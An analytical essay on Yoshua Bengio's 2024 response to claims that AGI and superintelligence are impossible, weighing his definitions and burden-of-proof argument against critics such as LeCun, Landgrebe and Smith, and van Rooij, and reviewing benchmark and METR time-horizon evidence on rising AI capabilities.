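# Bengio's reply to the claim that AGI and superintelligence are impossible

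## Bengio's essay and what it means by AGI

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and underlies almost all current AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Since 2023 he has publicly warned that very capable AI systems could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. On 9 July 2024 he published an essay on his website, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which answers people who see no need to worry.

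The essay is about two kinds of AI that did not exist when Bengio wrote it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches human experts at intellectual work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses all humans at such work. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, prompted the debate. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

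The essay came out of a year of argument. In 2023 Bengio wrote *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue between a doubter and someone worried about dangerous AI. He then took part in many debates, often with LeCun, a friend and at the time Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with him on much of this. For the seven months before the essay, he also chaired the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, for which more than 70 experts surveyed the research, with a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

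### The burden of proof

Bengio starts from the premises that companies are racing to build AI that is smarter than people and that nobody yet knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend. If it went wrong, all of humanity could be lost. He concludes that anyone who wants to say "no worry" should first have "very strong evidence", and he finds that most of the arguments he has heard fall far short of that.

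The reasoning is ordinary decision theory. The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. When the loss is enormous, the product stays large unless the probability is tiny, so anyone who dismisses the danger has to show that the probability is tiny. If the impossibility thesis, the claim that no machine will ever reach AGI, were true, the probability of harm from AGI would be zero.

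Bengio sorts the doubts about whether and when advanced AI will arrive under three headings:

- **AGI and ASI are impossible, or centuries away.** His answer turns on what people mean by intelligence.
- **AGI is possible, but only in many decades.** People who think this often add that regulation can wait. Bengio replies that nobody can be sure AGI is not one trick away from current methods, and that laws and treaties themselves take years or decades to put in place.
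- **AGI is possible, but ASI is not.** On this view humans already stand at the peak of possible intelligence. Bengio thinks that very unlikely, though he grants that nobody can disprove it. He adds that danger does not require an AI with every human ability. One that matched the best AI researchers would be enough, because its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies without pause, and their research might lead from AGI to ASI within months.

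Bengio's grouping of "impossible" with "centuries away" is a little imprecise, because the first is a claim about principle and the second is a forecast. An argument from physics or the theory of computation might settle whether AGI is possible in principle, but someone who lost that argument could still be right that AGI is centuries away.

### Three slogans

In the section on impossibility, Bengio addresses three common claims about AI. He objects that such claims tend to conflate separate concepts.

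Used as an argument against AGI, "AIs will never be conscious" conflates consciousness with capability. Bengio notes that science does not understand consciousness well and that it is unclear whether AGI or ASI would need it. The danger depends on what a system can do and what goals it has, so a system that could kill people, and had that as its goal, would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything. Bengio answers the possible objection that goals require consciousness by pointing out that goal-driven AI systems already exist. A chess program, for example, steers reliably towards checkmate, and nobody has to suppose that it wants to win. AIs may never be conscious, but that would make AGI impossible only if nothing unconscious could do expert intellectual work, which is the point in dispute.

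The claim that "AIs cannot have true intelligence" confuses the human way of being intelligent with the ability to solve problems. Bengio concedes that AIs lack true intelligence if "true" means the human way, since they process information and reason differently from people. But he considers this a distraction in a discussion of catastrophic risk and asks instead, "What can the AI achieve? How good is it at problem-solving?"

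He answers "the AIs just predict the next word" in the same way. The phrase describes how an LLM works, and Bengio is asking what it can accomplish. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further in defence of next-word prediction, according to Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He considers predicting text a special kind of task. To do it well, he argues, a system must learn grammar and a great deal about the world, so mastering language makes much broader abilities possible. Human brains work differently, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas thinks the linguistic and reasoning abilities of LLMs, by contrast, do not separate cleanly.

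Bengio's reply does not depend on that theory, since he can point to the abilities without explaining where they come from. But it does not answer critics who use the slogan to mean that training on next-word prediction limits what a system can ever learn to do. LeCun holds a version of this view. It is a claim about capability and involves no confusion, and only evidence about what the systems can do could support or refute it.

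### The definition and the conclusion Bengio draws

Bengio defines AGI and ASI together as a level of capability at which an AI is "as good as, or better than, a human expert" at "basically any cognitive task". He excludes "problems that require physical actions", so a machine that cannot fold laundry could count as AGI. The definition does not depend on how the machine performs the tasks.

The definition compares an AI with an expert in each task. No single person is an expert in law, organic chemistry and Portuguese poetry, so an AI that met the definition would already exceed every individual human in breadth of expertise. The word "basically" allows for a few exceptions, but Bengio does not say how many.

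Bengio points to a long rise in what AI systems can do, illustrated with a chart of benchmark results, and to the many narrow tasks at which computers already beat people. He sees no scientific reason to think that humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. From this he concludes only that ASI is "plausible" and that the possibility of AGI and ASI "cannot be ruled out" on scientific grounds. He does not claim here that either will arrive. He doesn't need to, because he places the burden of proof on opponents who want to dismiss the danger, and they cannot dismiss it while AGI and ASI remain possible.

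Many remote possibilities cannot be ruled out, and if Bengio's case rested only on that, a critic could accuse him of repeating Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite loss should govern our choices however improbable it is. He answers this charge near the end of the essay by citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability to AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. That is far above the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's wager suspect. He adds that the losses don't have to be infinite to matter. His case for precaution therefore needs some reason to put the probability well above zero, as well as the bare possibility. The survey gives only weak support for this, since it records expert intuition about something that has never happened. Bengio himself says that such polls are not enough on their own to drive policy.

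### Is human intelligence general?

Bengio measures machines against human experts. Yann LeCun, who has debated him before, thinks the idea behind that standard is confused. In December 2025 LeCun told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said the phrase means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his example of chess, at which "we suck" because our brains lack the memory and speed to search many lines of play.

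Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, developed this into a full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that survival required. Walking is easy for us and chess is hard, but the reverse has been true for computers, which suggests that our sense of what is simple reflects our own history. People call human intelligence general either because an educated adult can do many kinds of things or because humans can train for any given task. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what humans can do, so humans have it by definition. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, shows how far training can take a person, but ordinary software plays much better.

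Goldfeder and colleagues then sort existing definitions of AGI by how they fail. Some cover every computable task, which no system with finite resources could do well. A related result, the "no free lunch" theorem, is that no single learning algorithm is best on every problem. Other definitions cover only what humans can do, so "general" is the wrong word for them. Still others require testing a system on an endlessly growing list of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues would aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

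Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun on the social network X, writing that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains, like the large AI models, are approximate Turing machines that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both positions could be right, because Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources and LeCun about what it manages with the resources it has.

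Very little of this damages Bengio's definition. Goldfeder and colleagues do reject a similar one, Hassabis's description of AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". They call it inconsistent because it centres on humans and leaves out physical tasks, as Bengio's also does. But the fault lies in the word "general", and every step of Bengio's argument would survive if he called his threshold "expert-level AI" instead. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are quibbling over words, and answer that words matter a great deal when they set the goal of a whole field. Bengio, however, is describing a level of ability at which he thinks people should be worried, not setting a goal.

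Their case for specialisation doesn't apply to Bengio's definition either. They expect a machine built only to fold proteins to beat a generalist machine at that task, but Bengio requires a generalist only to match human experts. His definition also doesn't depend on how a system works, so a bundle of specialist programs that met this standard would qualify. The objection about testing is stronger. Bengio doesn't list the tasks covered by "basically any cognitive task", so people could argue for years over whether a given system met the definition. An example came in September 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, pointed out that neither company's statement included a definition or a test, and that no test is generally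 accepted.

The paper also doesn't support the view that AGI is impossible. It proposes building machines that can learn to outdo people at anything people do, which is at least as ambitious as Bengio's AGI and, by his reasoning, at least as dangerous.

### From one threshold to an uneven profile

Bengio has since put his name to a definition that people can score. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, a paper with 33 authors, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. It yields ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and the authors adapt tests designed for people to measure each one. They graded two OpenAI models:

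| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

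GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The authors call such a profile "jagged" and warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be severely impaired by amnesia. They chose the equal weights and accept that other graders might reach different totals. The project's website gives scores for these two models only, so the 57% describes a system that newer ones have long since surpassed.

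The 2025 definition sets a lower standard than the 2024 essay, requiring a system to match one well-educated adult rather than an expert in every field. Hendrycks and colleagues specify that they do not mean the combined skills of all well-educated adults. In another respect their test is stricter. Bengio held in 2024 that how an AI gets its results makes no difference to the risk, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have. They discount workarounds, such as feeding a model a very long text to make up for its lack of lasting memory, which they argue fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Where a workaround does succeed, the 2024 definition would count it and the 2025 score might not. The score is also capped at 10% for each ability, so a system that proves new theorems gets no more for mathematics than one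 that has mastered school calculus. The score measures how complete a system is by human standards, and is a much weaker measure of how powerful it is.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the difference and list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one able to engineer a pandemic and one able to attack critical infrastructure. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Bengio said that a few years earlier it might have been exciting to think of AI reaching human level, but "now it is meaningless", because future systems will be "extremely stupid and weak" at some things and still do great harm if the wrong people use them. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) also reports him saying that AI may already have dangerous capabilities, which is why he wants careful scientific testing. He said there will be no single AGI moment if abilities stay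 as uneven as they are.

At the same summit, Hassabis drew a different lesson from the same unevenness. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that a true general intelligence "shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness". On that view the gaps are a sign that AGI has not arrived, whereas Bengio sees them as a reason to stop waiting for it. Bengio's remark fits what he wrote in 2024, that an AI could be dangerous without covering all human abilities, and it makes the impossibility thesis less reassuring. If machines never master some human skill, the thesis would be true, or nearly true, by Bengio's definition, but a system without that skill could still help someone make a pathogen.

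## The argument from the brain as a biological machine

In his July 2024 essay, Bengio gives very little argument that a machine could match the human mind. His point that humans need not be the pinnacle of intelligence leaves open whether a computer could reach our level. He had given his reason in a May 2023 post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which proposes as "Hypothesis 1" that human-level intelligence is possible "because brains are biological machines". His June 2023 FAQ adds that scientists agree with this view of brains and that there is "no evidence of inherent impossibility" in building machines at least as intelligent as people.

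The argument has three premises:

1. Brains are machines, so human intelligence comes from physical processes.
2. People can discover the principles that make brains intelligent.
3. Those principles are computations, and a computation does not depend on the material that carries it out.

If all three are true, people can build computers with human-level intelligence or better.

The third premise is computational functionalism, the view that only the pattern of steps matters, not what carries them out. For example, a child with a pencil, a pocket calculator and a box of gears can all do the same long division. Bengio applies this idea to both intelligence and consciousness, but his argument about AGI needs only the part about intelligence, since he defines AGI by what a system can do.

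Bengio claims that anyone who rejects Hypothesis 1 must either posit "some supernatural ingredient" in human intelligence or reject computational functionalism. Those options reject the first and third premises respectively, but a person could accept both and still doubt the second, that anyone will ever implement the brain's principles in a computer. Bengio states this premise as a condition ("If we could figure out the principles") and supports it only by remarking that we already have many clues. Two of the most developed arguments against AGI are objections to this premise.

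### Materialists who think AGI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued since their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), published in October. They do not appeal to anything supernatural, and they describe their position as a version of strict materialism.

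Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody has an adequate mathematical model of that system, because computers run algorithms and an algorithm implements such a model. Explicit equations capture some systems well, but Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics can model "complex" systems only partially and for limited purposes. Energy flows through these systems, their parts depend on one another, context changes how they behave, and even the set of states they can be in changes. Human intelligence, they argue, is the product of such a system, a living body in a natural and social environment. They accept that LLMs are partial models of it, good at producing mostly correct syntax, but they think that nobody can model the whole, however fast the hardware.

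Their main formal argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the long-run average along one history equals the average over all possible histories, so anyone who watches one history for long enough learns what to expect. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round, a fair coin multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average growth factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

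After two rounds, a player who starts with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, yet three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000 because of a few enormously lucky players, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 50 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith then apply the idea to machine learning. Training adjusts a model until its average error on past examples is small. That average is a good estimate of future error only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will always differ from any sample of the past, and even excellent results in training and testing do not guarantee good performance later.

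The gamble does not prove that much. It is non-ergodic, but a line of arithmetic describes it completely, and the coin never changes. A learner who watched a few dozen rounds would know everything about it. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack the recurrent patterns that would make them predictable. So non-ergodicity is not enough for their conclusion. They also need human behaviour to contain too few recurrent patterns for a machine to learn from, and the mathematics of averages cannot settle that factual claim.

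### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

Their opponents argue from physics. According to the classical Church–Turing thesis, a simple abstract computer, the Turing machine, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he wanted, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can. The brain is a finite physical system that obeys physical laws. If the principle is true, a universal quantum computer could simulate the brain, so AGI is possible in principle.

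Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved. They add that physics gives us only very incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings.
- A simulation needs the brain's equations and its starting state. That means specifying roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with an environment that constantly exchanges energy and information with them. Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the brain would be uncomputable if we knew all this. They claim that we cannot find it out.
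- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system. It would not predict an open environment.

They reply similarly to people who appeal to the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. The theorem guarantees that suitable settings for the network exist, but not that training will find them, and it applies only where there is a fixed function to approximate.

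Landgrebe and Smith are therefore a counterexample to Bengio's claim that anyone who denies that AGI and superintelligence are possible must either appeal to the supernatural or disagree with computer science. They are materialists, and they say that in-principle simulation is compatible with their view, so this argument does not require them to reject computational functionalism either. They reject his second premise instead.

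### Does AGI require a model of the brain?

Their second objection is strong against any plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but AGI is a different goal. Alan Turing, who founded the theory of computing, gave an early form of Bengio's argument in a 1951 radio talk. He said that if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, quotes Turing's warning that this involves assumptions that people "can quite reasonably" challenge, among them that calculation could in principle predict what a brain will do. Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether physics limits how well anyone could scan, copy and predict a particular brain. But he separates that task from simulating some brain-like entity that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a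 person by conversation. Such a simulation could succeed even if no one could copy and predict a particular brain.

Bengio asks for even less resemblance to the brain, because he requires only that a machine do expert work as well as experts. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, without modeling a champion's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that Go has fixed rules and a fixed board, whereas a doctor may face a patient whose symptoms match no textbook description. The dispute is then about whether a machine can respond well enough to situations unlike those it learned from.

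Landgrebe and Smith show at most that a system has no guarantee of performing well when the data distribution changes. The guarantees of statistical learning theory cover only new data from the same distribution, but a system may still perform well without them, and human experts have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But on their own materialist view, a brain is a physical system that can draw only on its own past and that of its ancestors. So at least one physical system copes with a changing world without a complete model of it. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no computer could do the same, and they can't do so by appealing to non-ergodicity, because brains face it too.

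The third objection has a similar weakness. An exact simulation of a physicist's brain would not predict an open environment, but neither does the physicist. Given the same problems, the simulation would do physics as well as the physicist does, which is all that AGI requires in that field.

Landgrebe and Smith have another reason for treating machines differently. They think that intellectual ability rests on practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness, and that no training data for practical intelligence could ever exist. Bengio leaves physical tasks out of his definition, but that does not answer them if good reasoning depends on physical skill. Their argument raises a serious doubt about systems that learn mainly from text. However, they describe their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI as "modal and universal", and they would need more to extend the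 doubt to every possible machine. On whether learning systems can stay reliable under lasting change, they say only that they "remain confident" that such systems cannot, which is a forecast and much weaker than the mathematical impossibility they set out to establish.

### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

A second group of critics, including Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, grants Bengio even more. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thought is computation, so that some algorithm produces human behaviour. They claim to prove that nobody could find such an algorithm by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. AGI would then be possible only in principle, like flying pigs, a comparison they borrow from the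 philosopher Jerry Fodor.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Ingenia draws as many pairs as she likes from a distribution D and looks for a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way. The standard is very low. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B(s) the set of human-like ones in situation s, Ingenia succeeds if

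Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the score from guessing at random. n measures how much information a situation contains, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as n grows. Her program therefore has to beat chance only slightly, and her method has to find such a program only some of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

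They prove it intractable by linking it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver can sample bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver knows that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and has to say which is true.

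The proof works by contradiction. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could feed the labelled strings to this method and test the resulting program on fresh strings. The program would score above chance if and only if a predictive program exists, so Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual use but wrong about human behaviour in an enormous number of situations.

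Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that D changes meaning partway through. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might therefore learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, so the contradiction never arises.

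Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Every step applies as before, so the proof would imply that no machine could feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. The same reasoning would also "prove" that a computer cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

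The wording of the proof supports Guerzhoy. In the formal statement of AI-by-Learning, van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia sample from "a distribution" but never require that it come from people. Their proof uses an arbitrary case of Perfect-vs-Chance, which they describe as having "no special connection to human cognition". They have therefore shown that no method can quickly learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. The lack of any restriction on the distribution also undermines the claim that Ingenia's problem is easier than the real one. Her data are cleaner than any real engineer's, but she has to handle every possible distribution, while a real engineer needs to learn only one. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that an engineer can use, since chess players, for instance,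 nearly always make legal moves.

One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour does contain the hard patterns. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small and people need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become easy if the data include the written steps, but the task may become unfair if they are left out. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret key, and that failure would reveal little about intelligence.

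A repaired proof would also have to apply to the kind of AI that worries Bengio. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof is about learning from examples of human behaviour to reproduce what people do, including their mistakes. Bengio's AGI has to do expert work well, and it could learn partly from results, such as whether a piece of code runs.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is possible. He notes that a learner succeeds on a particular kind of data when it has the right inductive biases (built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others), and that we might never discover the right ones for AGI. In his May 2023 post, Bengio concedes that evolution gave human brains inductive biases that AI systems lacked, and says that researchers are trying to find them. The premise that they will succeed is therefore still a conjecture, though neither of these impossibility arguments refutes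 it.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Bengio's "Hypothesis 2" extends the argument to ASI: a computer that could learn as well as a human would generally surpass human intelligence, because computers have other advantages. An AI system can copy itself onto as many machines as it can access, and the copies can pool what they learn. It can also read the whole internet fairly quickly, while the human brain has a large capacity but takes in information slowly. Bengio also argues that engineers may be able to use designs that evolution could never have tried, because the brain had to run on about 12 watts, whereas a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses about a million.

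Bengio credits Geoffrey Hinton with much of this reasoning in the FAQ, and in the 2024 essay he refers readers who accept AGI but doubt ASI to Hinton's comparison of brains with digital computers. Hinton made that comparison in a May 2023 lecture at Cambridge, and the abstract appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). A brain is an analog device, and what it knows depends on the quirks of its hardware. Hinton calls such computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A brain can pass its knowledge to another brain only through teaching, which is slow. Digital computers use far more energy but can run the same neural network on many machines. Each copy trains on different data and computes adjustments to its weights, the numbers that store what the network has learned. The copies then average their adjustments, so each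 gains from the others' training. Digital networks can also learn by backpropagation, a procedure for finding how each weight contributed to an error, which Hinton says scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. He concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

In the FAQ, Bengio contrasts the bandwidth of computers, which can exchange trillions of weights, with that of people, who convey a few bits per second through language. At ten bits per second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to pass on a trillion numbers, even if each number were a single bit.

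Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, apply the idea to a system that only imitates human goals and ways of thinking. They argue that it could still surpass people by communicating faster and running many instances of itself in parallel. This makes the step to ASI easier to accept, since no single copy has to think better than a person. But it is not obvious that many copies of a competent chemist would together be a better chemist than any who has lived. They would do far more work but share the same blind spots.

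Computers already beat people at Go and other specialised tasks. This counts against the idea that humans are at the peak of possible intelligence, though separate systems that each excel at a narrow task do not prove that a single system could outdo people at everything.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, rejects the whole line of thought. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an October interview for the newspaper *Libération*, he summarizes Hinton as arguing that we have worked out how the brain functions, that we can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that combining what the copies learn leads to exponential growth and then superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan says, and he calls it science fiction, but he does not explain what is wrong with each step.

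Some of the steps are better supported than Jordan allows. Copying a trained network is routine, and Bengio cites research on pooled learning from 2012 and 2016 and notes that developers already use the method to train very large networks. The first step, as Jordan states it, does not match Hinton's lecture abstract, where Hinton bases his case for digital computers on how they differ from brains and needs no finished theory of the brain. Jordan's objection to the last step is stronger. Hinton gives good reasons to expect digital systems to acquire knowledge faster than people do, but faster learning need not become exponential growth. The copies might run out of new things to learn from data, or need slow experiments in the physical world before they could learn more.

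## The evidence from rising AI capabilities

In his 2024 essay, Bengio relies more on what machines have already done than on the argument from the brain, which is about what they could do in principle. The essay's chart shows AI abilities rising from 2000 to 2024 on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

Bengio credits a chart by Douwe Kiela and three colleagues, who updated their 2021 figure for Contextual AI's 2023 blog post *Plotting progress in AI*. Bengio's version covers ten benchmarks. The oldest ones test perception by having systems read handwritten digits (MNIST), label photographs (ImageNet) and transcribe telephone conversations (Switchboard). Others test language by asking questions about a passage (SQuAD 1.1) or whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and GLUE combines several such tasks. The most recent are closer to exams and include multiple-choice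 questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), a large mixed collection (BIG-Bench), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition mathematics (MATH).

These tests use different scales, so Kiela and colleagues convert every result X to a common one:

scaled score = (X − H) / |S − H|

H is the human score, and S is the best score any system had achieved when the benchmark came out. Every benchmark therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a system matches the human score. If people score 90% on a test and the best system at release scored 60%, a later system that scores 75% gets (75 − 90)/(90 − 60) = −0.5, halfway to the human score, and one that scores 93% gets +0.1.

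By 2024, many AI systems had surpassed human performance on benchmarks, and quickly on recent ones. Models reached the human score on GLUE within a year, and did so even sooner on SuperGLUE, the harder test meant to replace it.

A system that crosses the line has outscored particular people on a particular test. Those people were not always experts, and the usual human figure for ImageNet comes mainly from one researcher, who labelled 1,500 photographs. A high score on SQuAD doesn't mean that a system reads as well as a person, since the answer to every question is a phrase in the passage. Different systems also set the records on different tests, so the chart doesn't show any single system overtaking people on all of them. Kiela and colleagues themselves wrote that "our ability to gauge these abilities has never been worse", and they mainly blamed static benchmarks, whose questions never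 change.

### A rising trend and a possible ceiling

Bengio uses the trend only to argue that nobody can rule out AGI. Later in the essay he says that advances "could stall" and that AGI might then take decades. He objects to people who talk as though AI will stay at its present level forever.

A rising trend cannot show that there is no ceiling. Many processes that eventually level off follow a logistic curve:

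y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

In a logistic curve, L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the curve is halfway up. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly an ordinary exponential, L·e^(−kt₀)·e^(kt). We can estimate k from early data, but not L, because a curve with a much higher ceiling and a later midpoint would look the same. So someone who believes AI will level off just short of human experts can accept every point on Bengio's chart.

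The trend is still some evidence against the claim that AGI and superintelligence are impossible. Anyone who thinks AI cannot reach human level should be able to say roughly which abilities are out of its reach, and each test on which machines outperform skilled humans removes a candidate.

### The trend since 2024

Most benchmark scores stop at 100%, so a chart of them flattens even if the systems keep improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure without that limit. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give AI models the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

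p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half. A horizon of five hours means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

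The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. An increase from one hour to 27 is nearly five doublings, although METR changed some of the tasks during that time.

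METR's individual time horizon estimates are rough. In March 2026 it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed the human times for those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time is therefore much better established than the horizons themselves, unless METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

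The same multiple of human time can also mean different increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons less impressive. It applies less to the growth since March 2025, which began at about an hour, above the range where difficulty hardly rises.

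A more serious doubt is whether the trend carries over to work that can't be graded automatically. METR's update included some tasks that require judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models scored those arguments less well than people did. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam gets the extrapolated figures by converting scores from a separate capabilities index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion, but the conversion is unlikely to explain all of it. OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October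 2026, but much more slowly than the extrapolations.

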